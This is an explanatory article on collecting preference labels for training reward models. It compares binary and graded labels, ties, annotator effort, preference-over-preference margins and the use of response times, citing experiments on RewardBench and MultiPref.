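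The binary labels were also at a disadvantage because they were sampled at random. When the probability is 0.65, 35% of them favour the response that the larger model scored lower, while the three-level labels never do. The larger model led the RewardBench ranking at the time, so the finer labels also carried more information from a model that was already good at the test.

The gains were smaller in other comparisons. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, five-level labels beat binary labels by 0.4 points for Llama and by less than 0.1 for Gemma, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points. When Liu and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with a hinge loss, Llama's gain on RewardBench from five-level labels fell to 0.8 points.

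A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. The RewardBench accuracies (in %) were:

| Share of ties | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 49.3 |

Training only on ties fails because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward. The other mixes of ties and decided pairs show no clear pattern, and standard deviations reach 1.8 points. Still, a model trained on 75% ties does about as well as one trained on four times as many decided pairs.

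Ties had a larger effect on the predicted probabilities. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss measured against the larger model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A developer who mainly wants sensible gaps between scores might therefore get much of the benefit just by adding an "equally good" option.

Human grades probably vary more than these simulated ones, since annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. Such disagreement doesn't violate the assumption, because opposite errors can cancel out, but it reduces the benefit of grading.

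A developer could easily test the assumption by showing 100 pairs to 40 people each, with half choosing only a side and half using the full scale. If the numbers assigned to the grades are right, the average graded label should match the share of votes on both clear and close pairs. If graded labels average 0.70 on pairs where 95% of people prefer the same response, as could happen when one response has an obvious spelling mistake, the labels are biased, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

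### Evidence from personality questionnaires

Psychologists have compared graded and binary choices, because many personality tests ask people which of two statements describes them better. Binary choices make it harder to agree with everything, but they carry little information.

In *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018) had people compare pairs of statements on a five-point scale, from preferring the first "much more" through "about the same" to preferring the second "much more". They grouped the statements in threes and asked about every pair in each group, so the test had as many questions as one that rates each statement separately. Graded comparisons and separate ratings gave similar results. In their earlier work, binary choices among groups of four were less reliable than five-point ratings.

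*Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High* also found that more response categories led to higher reliability. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* compared formats with two, four and five response options. The comparison included how people reacted to each format and how much it was affected by habits such as favouring extreme answers. One of its researchers told the University of Illinois that ordinary forced choice is often less reliable than rating scales and harder to answer. The university's report calls the graded format, which was tested on more than 4,000 people, a promising alternative.

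The findings support the idea that people can meaningfully express how strongly they prefer something. But a personality questionnaire measures the person answering it, while a preference dataset measures the responses being compared. Someone who always chooses "much more" answers consistently, which can make a personality score look reliable. In a preference dataset, the same habit makes the grades depend on who judged the pair.

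### What a grade costs in time and effort

Grading could make a comparison easier or harder. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report that test takers complain about having to choose between two statements that fit them equally well, and suggest that letting them show how strongly they prefer one could make them more engaged. An annotator who can label a doubtful choice "slightly better" may also hesitate less. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that explicit strength labels take more effort and that people may judge their own certainty poorly.

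Annotator fatigue is a reason to collect more information from each comparison. *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* notes that comparing every pair takes 105 judgements for 15 items and 435 for 30, which can tire people and lower the quality of their answers. If annotators become careless late in a session, the break-even rule overstates the value of the extra binary comparisons that a developer could buy instead of grades.

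A pilot can measure how much time grades add for a particular task. Annotators would label some batches with grades and some without, in random order, while the software times each comparison. The pilot has to be fairly large because judgement times vary a lot. If their standard deviation is as large as their mean, detecting a 10% increase takes about 1,600 comparisons in each condition, although comparing each annotator's own times with and without grades reduces that number.

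The pilot should also compare which response annotators prefer with and without grading. Their choices may become more accurate if grading makes them read more carefully, which would be another benefit of the extra time, or less accurate if it tires them. Even a small change in accuracy matters, since reversed preferences damaged the reward models in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments far more than slightly wrong grades did.

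### More pairs or more annotators

The simplest alternative to grades is more binary comparisons. New pairs cover new prompts and new kinds of response, which a grade on an old pair can't do. If a dataset contains no medical questions, "much better" labels on recipes won't teach the reward model to recognise a dangerous dose.

Grades are more worthwhile when suitable pairs or qualified annotators are scarce. In the earlier example, the safer answer won all five comparisons about drug doses. That result is only 1.9 times as likely with a gap of 6 as with a gap of 2. If all five labels are also "much better", the result is more than 100 times as likely with the larger gap, under the thresholds used here. Finding and paying a pharmacist for dozens more comparisons would cost far more than asking for five grades.

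On a close pair, a second annotator's vote adds another 0.25 to the information, while a grade adds 0.07. On a pair with a gap of 2, the second vote adds 0.10 and the grade 0.19. The second vote takes a whole extra comparison, so a quick grade still adds more information for the annotator time it takes.

If a second annotator votes the opposite way, that shows people may disagree about the pair, an advantage the information calculation leaves out. From a single "much better" label, a developer can't tell whether someone else would have strongly preferred the other response. A developer who needs to find contested answers should pay for more annotators on at least a sample of pairs.

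### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators can also judge which of two preferences is stronger, instead of giving each one a fixed grade. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), each label records whether the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts. With this method, it doesn't matter where an annotator would draw the line between "better" and "much better".

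The method uses the weaker preference to set a margin for the stronger one. Its loss is

−log σ(d_strong − m),

where m is the reward gap that the model currently gives to the weaker pair. Training treats m as a fixed number, since it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also limit m to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these steps.

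The experiments tested the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Language models had scored the responses in the training data, and the differences between those scores determined which preference counted as stronger. Preferences were paired either at random or by "balanced" sampling, which used each preference equally often as the stronger one. UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as the scores, was used to measure how often each trained model beat a model trained with ordinary DPO.

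| Method | Accuracy on test pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | Wins against ordinary DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Margins from the scores | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Weights from the scores | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |

On both RewardBench and generated answers, random sampling did at least as well as margins from the scores, although it used only the order of the differences. Its 1.1-point lead in wins is about the size of the uncertainty. Balanced sampling predicted the test labels much better but produced worse answers. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it learned weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

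Random sampling also changes how often the model trains on each preference, because the model trains only on the stronger preference in each comparison. A preference stronger than 90% of the others gets about nine times as many updates as one stronger than 10%. The method therefore combines a margin with a weight, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

A smaller test used GPT-4.1-mini to compare preferences drawn from 5,000 examples. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for the model trained with margins from the scores. However, it scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on RewardBench (73.5% against 73.9%). The results have no confidence intervals, and neither test used human labels.

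Chittepu and colleagues argue that comparing the strength of two preferences demands less precision from people than giving scores. That is plausible when the two prompts are similar. It is harder to decide whether a correct tax calculation improves on a wrong one by more than a moving poem improves on a dull one. But RLHF makes this kind of trade-off between prompts, and grades collected one pair at a time address it only indirectly.

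The extra time depends on who judges which of two preferences is stronger. A new annotator has to read two prompts and four responses, and the main experiment used two of these judgements for every original preference. If a comparison takes two minutes, that could add eight minutes per original preference. It would take less time to ask annotators, after every second comparison, which of their last two preferences was stronger.

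### Inferring strength from agreement and response times

Kaufmann and colleagues try to avoid asking annotators for grades. Their method, ResponseRank, uses any signal that may reflect preference strength, such as how quickly someone answered or how many annotators agreed, to sort comparisons from strongest to weakest. It then trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

Suppose an annotator answered one comparison in 2 seconds and another in 5. If the reward gaps in favour of the chosen responses are d₁ and d₂, the probability of this order is

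[e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] × [e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)].

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which always comes last, so the loss also pushes both gaps above zero. With gaps of 2 and 0.5, the probability is 46%, and with the gaps swapped it is 14%. With only one comparison, the formula becomes σ(d), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The method can restrict each ranking to one annotator, so a slow reader doesn't look like someone with weak preferences. This would also help with grades, because one person's "better" would never be compared with another's. But the method discards ties, so an annotator who gives every pair the same grade adds no information about preference strength.

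In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using 61–83% as much data. A good strength signal therefore helped as much as collecting 20–64% more pairs. Shuffling the times made the results worse, which confirms that the signal itself helped.

The results on MultiPref, averaged over 30 runs, depended on how preference strength was measured. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points over the Bradley-Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the strength that annotators stated themselves ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

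This result is discouraging for grades, although it comes from a two-level scale and a method that can use stated strength only when an annotator's labels differ. It also fits the calculation for careless grades, where noise removes most of the gain.

Using agreement between annotators saves money only for developers who already have several labels per pair. For a developer who now collects one label per pair, 100 pairs need 100 judgements, while 70 pairs with four labels each need 280. Annotators are paid for judgements, so the labelling would cost more even with 30% fewer pairs.

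Response times were a poor indicator of preference strength on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, which included stating the strength of each preference and writing a justification, obscured the link between speed and strength. Long responses are also a problem because annotators spend most of the time reading. A developer who wants to test response times should ask which response is better, record how long the annotator takes to answer, and only then ask for the grade. This adds no work for the annotators, and the developer can compare the times with the grades before relying on the times.
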